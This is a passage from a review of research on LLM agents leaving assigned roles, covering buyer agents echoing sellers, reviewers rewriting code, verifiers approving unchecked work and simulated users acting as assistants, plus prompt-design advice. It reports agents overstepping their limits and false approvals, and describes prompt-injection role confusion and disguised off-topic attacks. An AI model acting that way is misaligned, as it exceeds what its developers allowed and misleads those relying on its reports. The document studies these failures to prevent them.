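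Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in 64 to 73 percent of conversations, whichever version of the prompt it received. The OpenAI models responded inconsistently, and the improvements were modest overall. Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that better prompts can reduce echoing but not eliminate it.

The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because the boundary in the hotel prompt covers whose interests the agent serves but not how it should speak. An agent playing the customer could follow the boundary, get a good price and still write "We look forward to welcoming you." A prompt that prohibited confirming bookings or offering services would have been a more direct test.

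The shortest description is also ambiguous, since a "customer agent" could be someone who serves customers. The rest of the prompt has the agent book a room for a human who never appears in the conversation. Chat models normally receive the other party's messages under the label "user", which also marks the person they are supposed to help, so a model could easily mistake the hotel for its client. In its private reasoning, one Gemini 2.5 Pro agent playing the customer wrote that "the user wants me to book a hotel room", although it was talking to the hotel. Telling the hotel that it "will be getting Room 103" makes sense on this reading, because a travel agent would say that to a client. Some of the recorded echoing may be an agent speaking in its own role to the wrong party, though that can't explain o3's proposal to sell batteries.

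### Naming the role in every reply

Changing the reply format worked better. Shekkizhar and colleagues required each reply to have two fields, a short description of the agent's role followed by the message, and passed only the message to the partner. With this format, echoing averaged about 9 percent across 24 configurations with GPT and Claude Sonnet models.

The test left out the Gemini models, which failed when they had to combine tools with structured output. The size of the improvement is hard to judge because the earlier averages of 33 to 38 percent include the Gemini models, of which Flash echoed most, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 already had low rates with ordinary replies. The test also doesn't show whether the format would reduce echoing in Flash. A developer could find out by asking the model to state its role on the first line of an ordinary reply and removing that line before sending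 the reply.

Periodic reminders of the role failed, largely because of how the researchers delivered them. Every few turns, the system appended the role description to the agent's own last message in the conversation history, and the agent then mistook these additions for part of its normal style. One customer agent, already writing like hotel staff, told the hotel's agent that its reservation for Room 103 was confirmed. It then wrote the heading "Internal reassertion of my identity instruction" where the hotel's agent could read it.

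Hidden reminders have done better with newer models. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open-weight models play a student with ADHD who describes a school day to a friend in a 28-turn conversation. The reminders appeared only in the student's prompt, and only for its next reply. Four models judged how strongly the student showed 18 symptoms, on a scale from 0 to 54.

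| Reminder | Reduction in the rate of decline |
|---|---|
| Two sentences telling the model to remember its persona | 22–27% |
| The full description again | 35–38% |
| New advice on the traits that had faded or grown too strong | 87% |

Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6. None of the reminders stopped the decline, and sending them only when the score had changed was no better overall than a fixed schedule. The 87 percent figure calls for some caution, because the model that wrote the advice was given the student's scores on the same 18 symptoms that determined the result. Leins and colleagues also measured fading traits, and a student can become less distracted without starting to speak as the friend. Their results show that reminders needn't disrupt a conversation, but they don't show that reminders would keep a buyer from starting to speak for the seller.

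### Clients that start giving advice

*SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026) uses the same definition of echoing in a study without sellers or prices. The study paired a client who needs help with a partner who listens and responds. In one conversation, the client says it feels overwhelmed by financial planning, and the partner suggests starting with the client's goals and what it can set aside each month. In its next message, the client asks the partner, "Have you thought about creating a budget first?" and later assures it, "I'm here for you."

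Luo and Laban suspected that the record of the conversation contributed to the problem. If both agents receive a transcript with the same speaker labels, the labels can't fit both points of view. Their method stores who said what, then relabels the transcript for each agent, marking its own messages "self" and the other agent's "partner". The words and their order stay the same.

They tested all nine pairings of GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Plus. With the ordinary transcript, human annotators found echoing in 9 to 82 percent of conversations, depending on the pairing, with the highest rate when GPT-4o-mini talked to itself. With the relabelled transcript, the annotators found no echoing.

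Relabelling the transcript probably reduced echoing, but it is less certain that the rate fell to zero. With the ordinary transcript, the study's LLM judge usually found slightly less echoing than the annotators did. With the relabelled transcript, it still flagged 3 to 24 percent of conversations, and the annotators rejected every case. If zero is correct, the judge went from slightly undercounting echoing to greatly overcounting it when only the transcript labels changed.

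Relabelling may also help less with the buyers. In the sales experiments, each agent already had a separate record that labelled its own messages "assistant", and the agents echoed anyway, so a shared transcript can't be the cause there. Labelling the other party "user" could still be the cause, because "user", unlike "partner", suggests someone to serve. Running the hotel negotiations with Luo and Laban's labels would test this.

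### Simulated users that help the assistant

Developers often test a service agent on simulated customers played by another language model. If the simulated customer starts acting as the assistant, it can make the agent being tested look better than it is.

*Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) tests this by having a simulated user ask a multiple-choice question. The assistant replies that it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. The simulated user keeps its role if its next message doesn't give an answer. Over 2,000 questions, GPT-4o kept the role 39 percent of the time and GPT-4o-mini 80 percent. The larger of two Llama models also did worse than the smaller, and the paper concludes that better assistants are worse at simulating users.

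The test is rather strict because it counts any message that mentions one or two of the options as a failure. A user who asks "Could it be the first one?" might therefore fail, and the researchers had no human score to compare against. But a model they trained on the user's side of about 344,000 real ChatGPT conversations stayed in the user role 94 percent of the time, so much of GPT-4o's failure seems to come from its training as an assistant.

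Naous and colleagues then had GPT-4o help simulated users with maths and programming tasks. The assistant scored 74.6 percent when GPT-4o also played the user and 57.4 percent when the specially trained model did. They regard the lower score as more realistic. It may also be partly unfair to the assistant, because the trained user revealed less of the information in the task and often added demands of its own.

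Newer models seem to play customers more reliably, at least in conversations with a clear service agent. *EgoBench* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) checks every message from a simulated customer for four faults, one of which is acting as the service agent. With GPT-5.6-luna as the customer, 94.0 percent of conversations had no faults, so the customer acted as the service agent in at most 6 percent. Adding one agent to send back faulty messages and another to summarise the conversation raised the fault-free share to 96.8 percent with GPT-5.6-luna, and from 89.4 to 97.7 percent with Qwen3.5-397B.

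*τ-Knowledge* (2026) reports a similar result for simulated customers in another benchmark. Annotators found that only 4 of 194 conversations contained errors that could prevent the agent from completing the task. But this count would not include a customer that sounded like the service desk if the agent could still complete the task.

Some developers also address the problem in the prompt. *ISE* (2026) describes a "perspective lock", an instruction that tells the simulated user to keep providing information, to counter its habit of acting like an assistant. Others change the model's activations, as Yang and colleagues did with ChatDev's Reviewer. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 3.5 9B reflect on the same conversations as the user and as the assistant. They then used the average difference in activations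 between the two roles to push the model towards the user's role.

The push made the messages shorter and more casual, but it also made the model exaggerate the part. When the model played a student who needed help with maths, 12.7 percent of its messages contained a mistake without the push and 24.7 percent with the strongest push. The figure for real students was 9.7 percent. The model's overall similarity to the real students rose only from 2.61 to 2.73 on a five-point scale. A prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning and described the particular student's habits and usual message length scored 3.50 without any push. Adding a strong push to detailed profiles lowered the scores, because the model then played a generic user instead of the student in the profile.

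## Why models leave narrow roles

The studies of these six cases suggest five explanations. Training may give models a habit of helping that persists even when they are assigned a narrow role. A model may mistake the text it should process for a request. Its role may be unclear, or its instructions may lose influence as the conversation grows. Finally, an agent may do another agent's job because it is able to and doing so advances the overall task. Several of these explanations can be true at once, but they predict different effects from larger models, more reasoning and firmer wording.

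| Explanation | Larger models | More reasoning | Firmer wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit of helping | No better unless their training differs | Little change | Some help, least where the role means withholding something |
| Text mistaken for a request | Better only if they rely more on labels | Some help, since the model can work out who is speaking | Helps if it identifies the source of the text |
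| Unclear role | Better at guessing what the developer meant | Helps with vague roles, not contradictory ones | Clear wording removes most of the problem |
| Fading instructions | Better if they handle long conversations better | Helps if the reasoning restates the role | Helps early, while later turns need reminders |
| Doing the neighbour's job | Worse, because they can do more jobs | Worse, because they find more left to do | Helps if the boundary outranks the shared goal |

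These predictions are rough, partly because larger models usually differ from smaller ones in training as well as size.

### A habit of helping

Preference training could teach this habit if people tend to choose the answer that does more. Researchers have mostly studied length, which is easier to measure. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that preferred answers in training data tend to be longer than rejected ones, and that training greatly amplifies a slight difference in the data. The reward model, a separate model trained to predict people's choices, is part of the problem. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) measured how well superficial features such as wordiness predicted which of two answers was chosen. The average correlation was 0.36 for reward models' choices and −0.12 for people's, so the reward models gave higher scores for features that people, if anything, slightly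 disliked.

Other results weaken this account. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that length had only a modest effect on people's choices. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on short and long versions of correct answers to school maths problems. One model scored the long versions higher, but state-of-the-art models sometimes scored them lower. Length is also a poor measure of whether a model has left its role, since a reviewer can write a long review without touching the code. For the tutor, whether training penalises refusals matters more than length, and *Preference learning in shades of gray* found that a refusal had little influence on which answer people preferred.

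A training experiment by Zhu and colleagues provides more direct evidence, because it varied the reward and kept the model the same. When they rewarded Qwen3-4B only for working code, its average excess edit distance was 0.189. Penalising needless edits as well reduced this to 0.050, and the model passed slightly more tests. Training a small set of added weights reduced the excess almost as much, to 0.051, which Zhu and colleagues take as a sign that minimal editing is a preference and not a new skill. The experiment shows that rewarding only correctness can leave a small model making bulky edits, but it can't show that GPT-5.5 acquired the habit in the same way.

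Models' activations also show evidence of a default assistant character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models play 275 roles, averaged the activations for each role, and looked for the direction along which the roles differed most. In every model, this direction ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to practical ones such as analysts and consultants. The default assistant was close to the practical end, and "generalist" was among the roles most similar to it in all three models. When the researchers pushed the activations away from the assistant, the models became more likely to take on another identity.

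These results suggest that the six cases involve two kinds of failure. In Llama 3.3 70B, the five roles nearest the practical end included reviewer, tutor and interpreter. A model playing one of these can overstep while staying in its assistant character, just by being as helpful as usual. A customer who haggles is presumably further from that default character, so a buyer that starts offering services has slipped back into it. Jeong and colleagues cite several studies in which models that were supposed to play users wrote long, polite, explanatory messages, much as an assistant would.

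Lu and colleagues found that coding and other bounded tasks kept models in their default assistant character, while emotional conversations and questions about the model's own nature drew them away from it. If so, models are most likely to behave like general assistants in narrow technical jobs.

But models don't always return to their default character. Qwen3-32B, one of the three models Lu and colleagues examined, rarely stopped playing the villain in tests by Ghate and colleagues. A habit of helping also doesn't explain the cases where TeamBench's Verifiers approved work without looking at the evidence, since they did less than their job.

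### Text that sounds like a request

A language model receives everything as one stream of text, including its instructions, the user's messages, any web pages it opens and its own earlier reasoning. Labels mark where each part comes from. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell tested whether models track these labels internally in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026). They placed identical passages of ordinary web text under five different labels and trained a simple detector to recognise the label from the model's activations. Because the passages were the same, the detector could learn only the effect of the labels.

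They then applied the detector to a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. On average, it gave the model's reasoning an 85 percent probability of being labelled as reasoning, and 83 percent after the researchers removed every label. The writing style had nearly the same internal effect as the label. In other models, text written in a user's style still registered mostly as user text when it was labelled as tool output.

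A model assigned to translate a document could mistake a question in the document for one from the user, because the two sound alike. When Hwang and colleagues told GPT-4o to proofread a request for a JavaScript function that reformats dates, it wrote the function. Ye and colleagues studied the same kind of confusion in attacks, where someone disguises instructions so that a model obeys them, and found that attacks succeeded more often when the confusion was greater.

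Their averages over six models and four jobs fit this explanation only partly.

| Text to process | Kept to the job |
|---|---|
| Maths problems | 73.8% |
| Coding requests | 61.2% |
| Reasoning questions | 49.3% |
| Bias questions | 20.8% |
| Summaries ending in a question | 5.1% |

The three kinds of text on which models do worst all contain questions that a model can answer in a few words. For example, GPT-4o was supposed to make a bias question sound more casual, but it output only "A. The old-timer". Coding requests are not among these three, even though many are plain commands such as "Write an SQL query", which suggests that sounding like a request is not the main cause.

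How often the models did their assigned job also depended on the job. They translated as instructed 52.6 percent of the time but changed the style as instructed only 30.1 percent of the time, although both jobs used the same five kinds of text. Some of that gap may come from the scoring, since a model asked for a more concise style could fail by dropping an answer option. Even so, the text's resemblance to a request can't be the only influence on whether models do the job.

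Ye and colleagues found that models also rely on plain statements about who wrote a text. A marker in ordinary words is such a statement, which may explain why the markers tested by Panthi and colleagues prevented most mistakes about where a pasted text ended, even though labels have little effect. This is a reason to prefer wording that identifies the source over wording that is merely stern. The same reliance could also explain why relabelling the transcript reduced echoing in Luo and Laban's study.

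Confusion about where a request comes from explains little of the bug fixers' behavior, because their request does come from the user and they respond by doing too much.

### Roles with missing or conflicting boundaries

Zhou and colleagues based their work on research in organisational psychology, which links ambiguous and conflicting roles to poorer performance in human teams. A case study from August 2026 describes a similar problem among coding tools.

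In *The Role Specialization Model (RSM)*, Fernández-y-Fernández and Aguilar Cisneros (2026) divided the work on a small desktop program for charting climate data among three tools. They assigned Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, to analyse the code and Qwen Code to restructure it. Gemini CLI found four weaknesses, including a single class that handled the interface, the data and the charts. It then made the improvements itself without being explicitly told to. That left Qwen Code with a date checker and ten tests to write.

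Fernández-y-Fernández and Aguilar Cisneros give three reasons why Gemini CLI went from analyzing the code to restructuring it. The instructions didn't specify where the analysis ended and the restructuring began. Both tools could restructure code. And once Gemini CLI had proposed the changes, switching tools would have meant moving the files and explaining the project again. This last reason explains only why the developer let Gemini CLI continue after it had started.

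The missing boundary is a plausible cause, but the researchers never repeated the task with a boundary in place. In an earlier step of the project, Gemini CLI was supposed to print 100 lines of sample data, but it twice tried to use tools that weren't available. It printed the data when the prompt included an instruction not to run commands or use tools. It might also have followed a limit on the analysis, though one success after two failures is weak evidence.

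A dispute on OpenAI's developer forum concerns a role that may contradict itself. In the thread *How to Curb GPT's Ambition to Become a Leader*, a developer describes a team of agents, built mainly with Claude Code, in which each part of the project has its own agent. A "main agent" is supposed only to start the others and watch for problems. The instruction files say that it must not assign tasks or define the other agents' scope. The developer has revised the files many times, but the main agent still assigns tasks in every new session unless the developer repeats the rule.

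One reply argues that this is "expected behavior, not disobedience". An agent has to send another agent a first message to start it, and the reply counts that message as a task. Watching for problems means judging the work, and the word "main" suggests a supervisor. The reply recommends renaming the agent a dispatcher, keeping the other agents' responsibilities out of its instructions, and having a script start those agents with fixed prompts.

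The contradiction is less strict than the reply claims, because the main agent could tell each of the other agents to begin the work described in its own file. The developer's account also suggests that the agent obeys when the rule is repeated, which it couldn't do if obedience were impossible. The rule may have less influence in a project file than in a message the developer has just typed. The agent's name and duties could still encourage it to manage, so the reply may be right about the cause even if obedience was possible.

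Poorly written roles probably contribute to several of the six cases. ChatDev's published description allows the Reviewer to fix bugs, and "customer agent" could be read as someone who serves customers. But models also broke the tutor's clear rule against complete solutions and the explicit rule in TeamBench's prompt that the Verifier can't change the code.

### Instructions that fade

The best evidence for fading comes from the buyer agents. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that echoing became more likely as the conversation went on. If an agent were equally likely to start echoing at any turn, the first lapse in a conversation of about ten turns would come, on average, no later than turn 5 or 6. The actual average was 7.6, so the risk probably rose, though the approaching end of the sale could explain the rise equally well.

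The timing also varied by model. Gemini 2.5 Flash began echoing at turn 6.9 on average and Gemini 2.5 Pro at turn 8.9, but GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 began around turns 3 and 4, too early for a long conversation to be the reason. Those two models echoed least often, so their averages rest on fewer cases.

Ghate and colleagues tested models as tutors and in other roles, and the first violation came early, after an average of 1.8 to 4.7 turns depending on the model and the role. The researchers acknowledge that their conversations, which had at most eight turns, were too short to show a slower decline. But the fading influence of instructions over a long conversation can't explain why a tutor gives away a solution in its second reply, when its instructions are only a few messages back.

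Fading explains even less about translators and bug fixers, which fail in their first reply. Translators were more likely to answer a question instead of translating it when the text was longer, but this was also true in most tests that put the instruction after the text, right next to the question. Fading is most convincing as an explanation for roles that require the model to keep up a certain manner. In the study by Leins and colleagues, for example, a simulated student with ADHD became less distracted as the conversation continued.

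### Doing the neighbour's job

In most of these teams, the same model plays every role, so a Reviewer can write code and a Verifier can fix the errors it finds. The strongest evidence that agents respond to unfinished work comes from TeamBench, where the Executor planned more after Kim and colleagues removed its access to the full requirements, although its abilities hadn't changed.

ChatDev's results only partly fit the explanation that agents leave their roles when they see unfinished work they are able to do. The Reviewer often oversteps by writing code that the program still needs, while the Programmer rarely does another agent's job. By the same explanation, the technology officer in ChatDev and the Architect in MetaGPT should overstep often, since neither is supposed to write the code, but both did so in only about 1 percent of cases. Their own duties may have kept them busy.

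The explanation also depends on what counts as the overall goal. A tutor that solves the problem completes the student's assignment but defeats the purpose of tutoring. A translator that answers a question instead of translating it produces nothing its developer can use, and a buyer that writes a sales proposal is doing the seller's job. Some of TeamBench's wrong approvals are also hard to explain this way, because a Verifier trying to finish the task properly would at least have checked the work.

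### Testing the predictions

Role disobedience does not consistently rise or fall with model size. In ChatDev, Yang and colleagues found about seven points less overstepping when they doubled the size of Qwen2.5, although overstepping should have increased if agents do it because they are able to. Yet the largest Qwen2.5-Coder model over-edited more than the second largest, and GPT-4o was worse than GPT-4o-mini both at ignoring questions in a text and at playing a user. In the sales conversations, both sizes of Llama 3.1 echoed less than many larger commercial models. Shekkizhar and colleagues suspect that training matters more than size. That fits a trained habit of helping, but it is weak evidence for this explanation, which makes no firm prediction about size.

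More reasoning did not reliably help either. Echoing was almost equally common at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Asking Llama-3.1-70B to think step by step barely improved its translations, and reasoning reduced over-editing in some models but not others. Extra reasoning should give a model a chance to notice a rule it overlooked, but it might not help a model that misunderstood who was speaking, because the reasoning could build on the same mistake. One buyer, for instance, treated the hotel as its user in its private reasoning. Ghate and colleagues kept reasoning to a minimum, so their results on tutors don't show whether more of it would help.

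A short instruction can keep models closer to the assigned task. Adding one clause that asked models to keep the original code reduced over-editing in all 50 settings, by about a third on average. Zhu and colleagues found a similar effect in smaller open-weight models, whose average excess editing fell from 0.176 to 0.121 while their pass rate rose from 78.8 to 82.8 percent. They describe over-editing as a "task-framing mismatch", in which the model behaves as if the user had asked for robust code rather than a small repair. In ChatDev, a short instruction about role boundaries, with two examples, also prevented many cases of agents overstepping their roles.

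Added instructions hardly reduced other failures. Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed at about the same rate with every version of its role, and an explicit order to treat questions as text fixed few of the summaries. The difference may be whether something in the conversation keeps encouraging the wrong behaviour. Nobody asks the bug fixer for 60 extra lines, so the added clause only has to overcome a habit. The translator is given a question it could answer, and the buyer keeps receiving messages that it may treat as coming from someone it should serve. In those roles, an instruction has to overcome both the habit and the influence of the input.

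Ghate and colleagues' results are consistent with this idea, although the researchers didn't vary the wording of the roles. Their interviewers broke the rules most often when candidates redirected the conversation. The web agent put an employee's wishes above company policy mainly when the employee built rapport and tried to steer its work.

There are exceptions in both directions. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a stricter system prompt greatly improved translations even though the user's message asked for a solution, perhaps because the prompt also made clear what to translate. The career coach studied by Nepal and colleagues almost never challenged anyone, even after its prompt asked it to. Participants didn't have to talk it out of challenging them. Prompting a model to do something it rarely does may be harder than prompting it to hold back, though a single coach running on GPT-4o is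 weak evidence for that.

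## Writing a restrictive role prompt, and the evidence for each part

A developer who wants an agent to only review code can narrow its role prompt one part at a time. The table shows this for an agent that reviews an online shop's code and reports to a Programmer agent. The code under review is a function that averages a product's ratings by dividing their sum by their number, so it crashes when a product has no ratings. The outputs are illustrative guesses, not test results.

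| Part | Text added to the prompt | Likely output (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Job title | You are a code reviewer. | Explains the crash, then supplies a new version of the function with extra input checks |
| One responsibility | Your one job is to find faults in the code and report them to the Programmer. | Explains the crash, then adds a corrected line of code |
| Exclusions | Do not write code or return a changed file. Describe each fix in words and leave it to the Programmer. | Three paragraphs that praise the code, explain the crash and suggest returning 0 when there are no ratings |
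| Output form | Return only a list. For each fault, give the line, the problem and the fix. | "Line 3. Crashes if there are no ratings. Return 0 in that case." |
| Examples | Good: "Line 8. Skips the last order. Extend the loop by one." Bad: the same entry with a rewritten loop as the fix. | The same entry, with less risk of code in the fix |
| Problems outside the role | If a fix depends on a decision about the product, put the question under "For the product manager" and don't answer it. | "Line 3. Crashes if there are no ratings. Handle this case separately." Then, for the product manager: "What should customers see when a product has no ratings?" |

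Until the last part, the reviewer still oversteps slightly, because returning 0 decides what customers see.

### Adding one part at a time

*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for agents that should turn away questions outside their job, comes closest to testing the parts of a role prompt separately. It includes prompts for 21 such agents, including a bank's help assistant and a travel booking assistant. Each agent received 50 questions within its role and 3,351 outside it, such as exam questions about anatomy or law. The researchers also disguised every off-topic question as part of the agent's job, often with an order not to refuse. The disguised questions are attacks, so the plain ones are a better guide to ordinary role disobedience.

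In one experiment, Lei and colleagues split the prompts into eight parts at their headings and added the parts in order. The labels below come from the published bank and booking prompts, which have the same eight headings. The percentages are averages of the results for five open-weight models.

| Part added | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised questions refused | Proper questions accepted |
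|---|---|---|---|
| Name, purpose and what the agent is not | 53% | 2% | 88% |
| Main duties | 59% | 5% | 88% |
| Allowed behaviour | 60% | 6% | 87% |
| Forbidden behaviour | 65% | 10% | 88% |
| Rules against manipulation | 83% | 27% | 86% |
| Set reply to requests outside the role | 89% | 34% | 82% |
| Examples | 90% | 31% | 81% |
| Summary | 86% | 30% | 81% |

The biggest gain came with the rules against manipulation. In the bank prompt, these include instructions to discard off-topic requests bundled with banking questions and to stay strictly within scope, so they also repeat the limits of the role. The list of forbidden behaviour added less, perhaps because the opening part already stated that the agent was not a bank teller or a financial adviser. The parts were always added in the same order, so the later ones also had less room to improve the results.

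With only the opening part of the prompt, Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model refused 89 percent of the plain off-topic questions, while Llama-3.3-70B refused 18 percent.

This is indirect evidence for a code reviewer, because the bank assistant should refuse an anatomy question, whereas the reviewer receives a proper request and does too much in response.

### A title or a list of duties

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide for developers who use its Claude models, says that even a one-sentence role makes a difference, but it gives no figures. A study from November 2026 measured the effect of adding duties to a role title in a prompt.

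In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight models from 2026 play senior roles that turn other people's material into a decision or a report. One prompt gave only the title and the task, such as "You are the Program Chair at a top ML venue." The other also listed five to seven duties.

In the peer-review task, an area chair recommends whether a conference should accept a paper, and a program chair makes the final decision. Both agents received the paper and four reviews. Three vague reviews argued against the conference's actual decision, and one specific review argued for it. When the prompt gave only a role title and a task, the program chairs sided with the vague majority in 48 percent of decisions on average, ranging from 20 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 71 percent for GLM-5.3. When the prompt listed the role's duties, including weighing evidence instead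 of counting votes, the average fell to 28 percent.

In another task, the chair of a parliamentary committee reported witnesses' claims, each of which came with two stated limitations, such as a small sample. Chairs left out both limitations in 47 percent of the claims they cited, and the duties lowered this to 33 percent. In a third task, a judge could check a lawyer's false statement against the record. Judges repeated such statements as fact in only 2.9 percent of rulings. The duties raised the share of rulings that openly corrected the error from 9 to 25 percent.

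Xie and colleagues conclude that stating the duties reduces these failures without eliminating them. For the program chairs, however, the remaining 28 percent may not be failures. Under the longer prompt, the models disagreed with the conference's decision 34 percent of the time when they saw the paper without any reviews, so the vague majority was no longer raising disagreement above that level. Under the shorter prompt, it had raised disagreement by 17 percentage points.

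Adding the duties also lowered agreement with the majority from 99 to 91 percent when three specific reviews supported the conference's decision and one vague review opposed it. In the longer prompt, the program chair's duties included deciding independently and paying attention to dissent, which may have made some models too ready to side with a lone dissenter.

The committee chairs might have improved more if their duties had been worded more exactly. None of the seven duties told the chair to keep a witness's limitations with the claim. The closest was to distinguish uncertainty from established findings. The study didn't test a more exact instruction. The failure rates are also uncertain, because three human annotators put the share of claims without their limitations anywhere from 14 to 85 percent in the same sample.

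These duties mostly address agents that do too little. The matching duty in the reviewer's prompt is to find and report faults, which matters because a reviewer that writes no code can still review poorly.

### One job per agent

Common advice to developers is to give each agent one job. A single-responsibility prompt names that job and nothing else, which makes it easier for a developer to recognise when the agent has left its role. But researchers have seldom tested this idea separately from other changes.

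When Cemri, Pan and colleagues divided maths problems among three specialists, they also changed the tools and the rule for ending the conversation. In MetaGPT, each new planning role also added a document. In TeamBench, narrow roles also came with restricted file access. The duties in OffTopicEval raised refusals of plain off-topic questions by six points, but the bank assistant had five duties rather than one.

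A cleaner test would change only the number of jobs in the reviewer's prompt and keep its tools, task and exclusions the same. One version might ask it to review code, and the other to review code and write tests. If the agent with two jobs rewrote the program more often, the extra job would be the likely cause.

The limit can also depend on the request. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6*, a guide to models released in 2026, has a sample policy that limits the agent to reporting its findings when someone asks for a review or a diagnosis. The agent may change files only if the request also asks for changes. Because this lets the same agent both review and repair, it suits a coding assistant with one user better than a team in which another agent is responsible for the repair.

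### Saying what not to do

Developers often use prohibitions. In a large collection of prompts taken from program code, *Prompts in the Wild* (2026) found at least one negative instruction in about 31 percent of prompts. Negative instructions made up only 7 percent of all instructions, and nine in ten of them were constraints or restrictions.

Anthropic advises developers to tell Claude what to do instead of what not to do. Its formatting example replaces a ban on markdown with a request for flowing paragraphs. But its sample prompts for limiting scope rely heavily on prohibitions. One tells a coding agent not to add features or tidy code beyond the request, and another tells it not to change files without a clear instruction. The technology site KOCPC reports similar advice from OpenAI for GPT-6 Astra, a model that stops to ask questions more often than its predecessor. OpenAI advises developers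 to specify which decisions the model can make alone and which need confirmation, instead of writing "don't ask questions".

There is little research on how well models obey prohibitions. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why prohibitions backfire, notes that most work on following instructions has dealt with positive ones. It reports that prohibitions only partly suppressed the unwanted output. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) cites earlier work in which rephrasing negated inputs affirmatively improved models' performance. This is weak support for rewriting every "don't" as a positive instruction, because understanding a negative sentence isn't the same as obeying a limit.

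The six cases don't settle the matter either. Zhu and colleagues reduced over-editing with a positive instruction, asking bug fixers to keep the original code, but didn't compare it with a ban on rewriting. TeamBench's Verifiers often tried to edit code even though their prompt stated that they couldn't.

The reviewer's prompt therefore forbids code and tells the reviewer to describe the fix instead, leaving it to the Programmer. This gives an agent that finds a fault a permitted way to respond. The precaution is reasonable, but none of these studies compares this combination with the prohibition alone.

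### The form of the reply and the examples

A fixed reply format makes unwanted work easier to detect, and buyers who had to name their role in every reply echoed less. But a model can follow the format without doing its assigned job. In Xie and colleagues' peer-review task, 99.7 percent of the outputs contained the required decision line, even though many of the decisions followed the vague majority.

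A form works best when the unwanted output doesn't fit in it. The reviewer's list has no place for a new file, but the entry for the fix could still hold a line of code. The developer could remove that entry, though reviews would be less useful, or have an ordinary program reject any entry that contains code. Similarly, *Don't Say It!* (2026) uses the word game Taboo to compare a prompt that forbids certain words with a system that blocks them while the model writes.

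Good and bad examples can show the model where its role ends. Anthropic calls examples one of the most reliable ways to steer format, tone and structure, and recommends varying them so that the model doesn't pick up an accidental pattern. The best evidence for using them to limit a role comes from ChatDev, where an instruction with one good and one bad example reduced overstepping. That test didn't separate the effect of the examples from that of the instruction.

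In OffTopicEval, adding examples made little difference on average. It raised refusals of plain off-topic questions by 12 points for Qwen3-30B and lowered them by 4 for Llama-3.3-70B. The published examples show only correct replies, and most illustrate rules stated earlier in the prompt, so they may have added little new information. The bad example in the reviewer's prompt, by contrast, covers a case that the other parts leave unclear. Neither study tests a bad example alone.

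### Problems that belong to someone else

A set reply gives an agent a way to decline. In its set reply, the bank assistant apologizes and lists what it can help with. Adding set replies in OffTopicEval raised refusals by six points for plain off-topic questions and seven points for disguised ones. The gain for plain questions may be nearer four points, because the paper gives two different figures for one of the Llama results.

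The reviewer needs to do more than decline, because the missing decision about products without ratings affects the program. The heading for the product manager lets the reviewer refer the question to them without answering it. Anthropic recommends a similar arrangement for agents that must never make payments. The developer lets the agent prepare a payment request for a person to approve, but gives it no way to send the money. Anthropic's guide adds that the accompanying prompt guides Claude but "doesn't enforce anything". None of these studies tested whether such a heading helps reviewers.

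### Pointing the model back to its role

Lei and colleagues also tried adding text after the user's question. One addition told the model to forget the text above, focus on the system prompt and decide whether to respond. The other told it to restate the question in its simplest form before deciding. To measure the effect, they combined the share of proper questions accepted, A, with the average refusal rate for plain and disguised off-topic questions, R:

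S = 2AR / (A + R)

This is the harmonic mean, which stays low if either rate is low. An agent that accepts everything or refuses everything scores 0. Llama-3.3-70B normally accepted 99.6 percent of proper questions but refused only 37.0 percent of the others, for a score of 53.9. After the reminder about the system prompt, it accepted 98.3 percent and refused 91.9 percent, for a score of 95.0. The score rose by 41 points, which Lei and colleagues' abstract reports as 41 percent.

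| Model | No addition | Restate the question | Return to the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 53.9 | 77.3 | 95.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 65.1 | 83.2 | 91.9 |
| Phi-4 | 71.9 | 88.6 | 86.8 |
| Mistral 24B | 81.0 | 84.6 | 88.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.9 | 57.5 | 51.2 |
| GPT-5 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 91.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 79.9 | 83.6 | 71.4 |

The reminder about the system prompt made Gemma 3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refuse proper questions. Gemma's acceptance rate fell from 74 to 37 percent. The reminder helped Mistral in English but greatly lowered its scores in Chinese and Hindi, so a developer would have to test it on the model in use and in the users' language.

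Both additions also required the model to begin its reply with "Yes" or "No". Deciding before answering could account for part of the improvement, but Lei and colleagues didn't test that requirement alone. A comparable addition for the code reviewer would ask it to decide which of its findings belong in a review before writing anything.

Fine-tuning was no substitute in this study. After training on 2,000 examples from ten other assistants, Qwen3-4B's score fell from 50.9 to 8.9.

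Newer or stronger models may need less help. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, scored above 97 without any addition. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol does.

### Must, should and recommend

The reviewer's exclusions are commands. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, August 2026) tested whether that matters by having twelve models play a company's purchasing assistant. The system prompt asked for good value and included an environmental regulation on purchases over $1,000. For printer toner, the cheapest supplier with the required certificate charged $5,200, while the cheapest without it charged $2,800.

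When the prompt stated that the regulation "requires" certified suppliers, ten of the twelve models complied every time. When the prompt presented the regulation as a neutral fact, compliance ranged from 19 percent for GLM 4.7 Flash to 100 percent for Qwen 3.5 Flash. The neutral version mentioned a regulation covering purchases from uncertified suppliers but didn't specify what the company had to do, so some of the drop comes from missing information rather than a softer tone.

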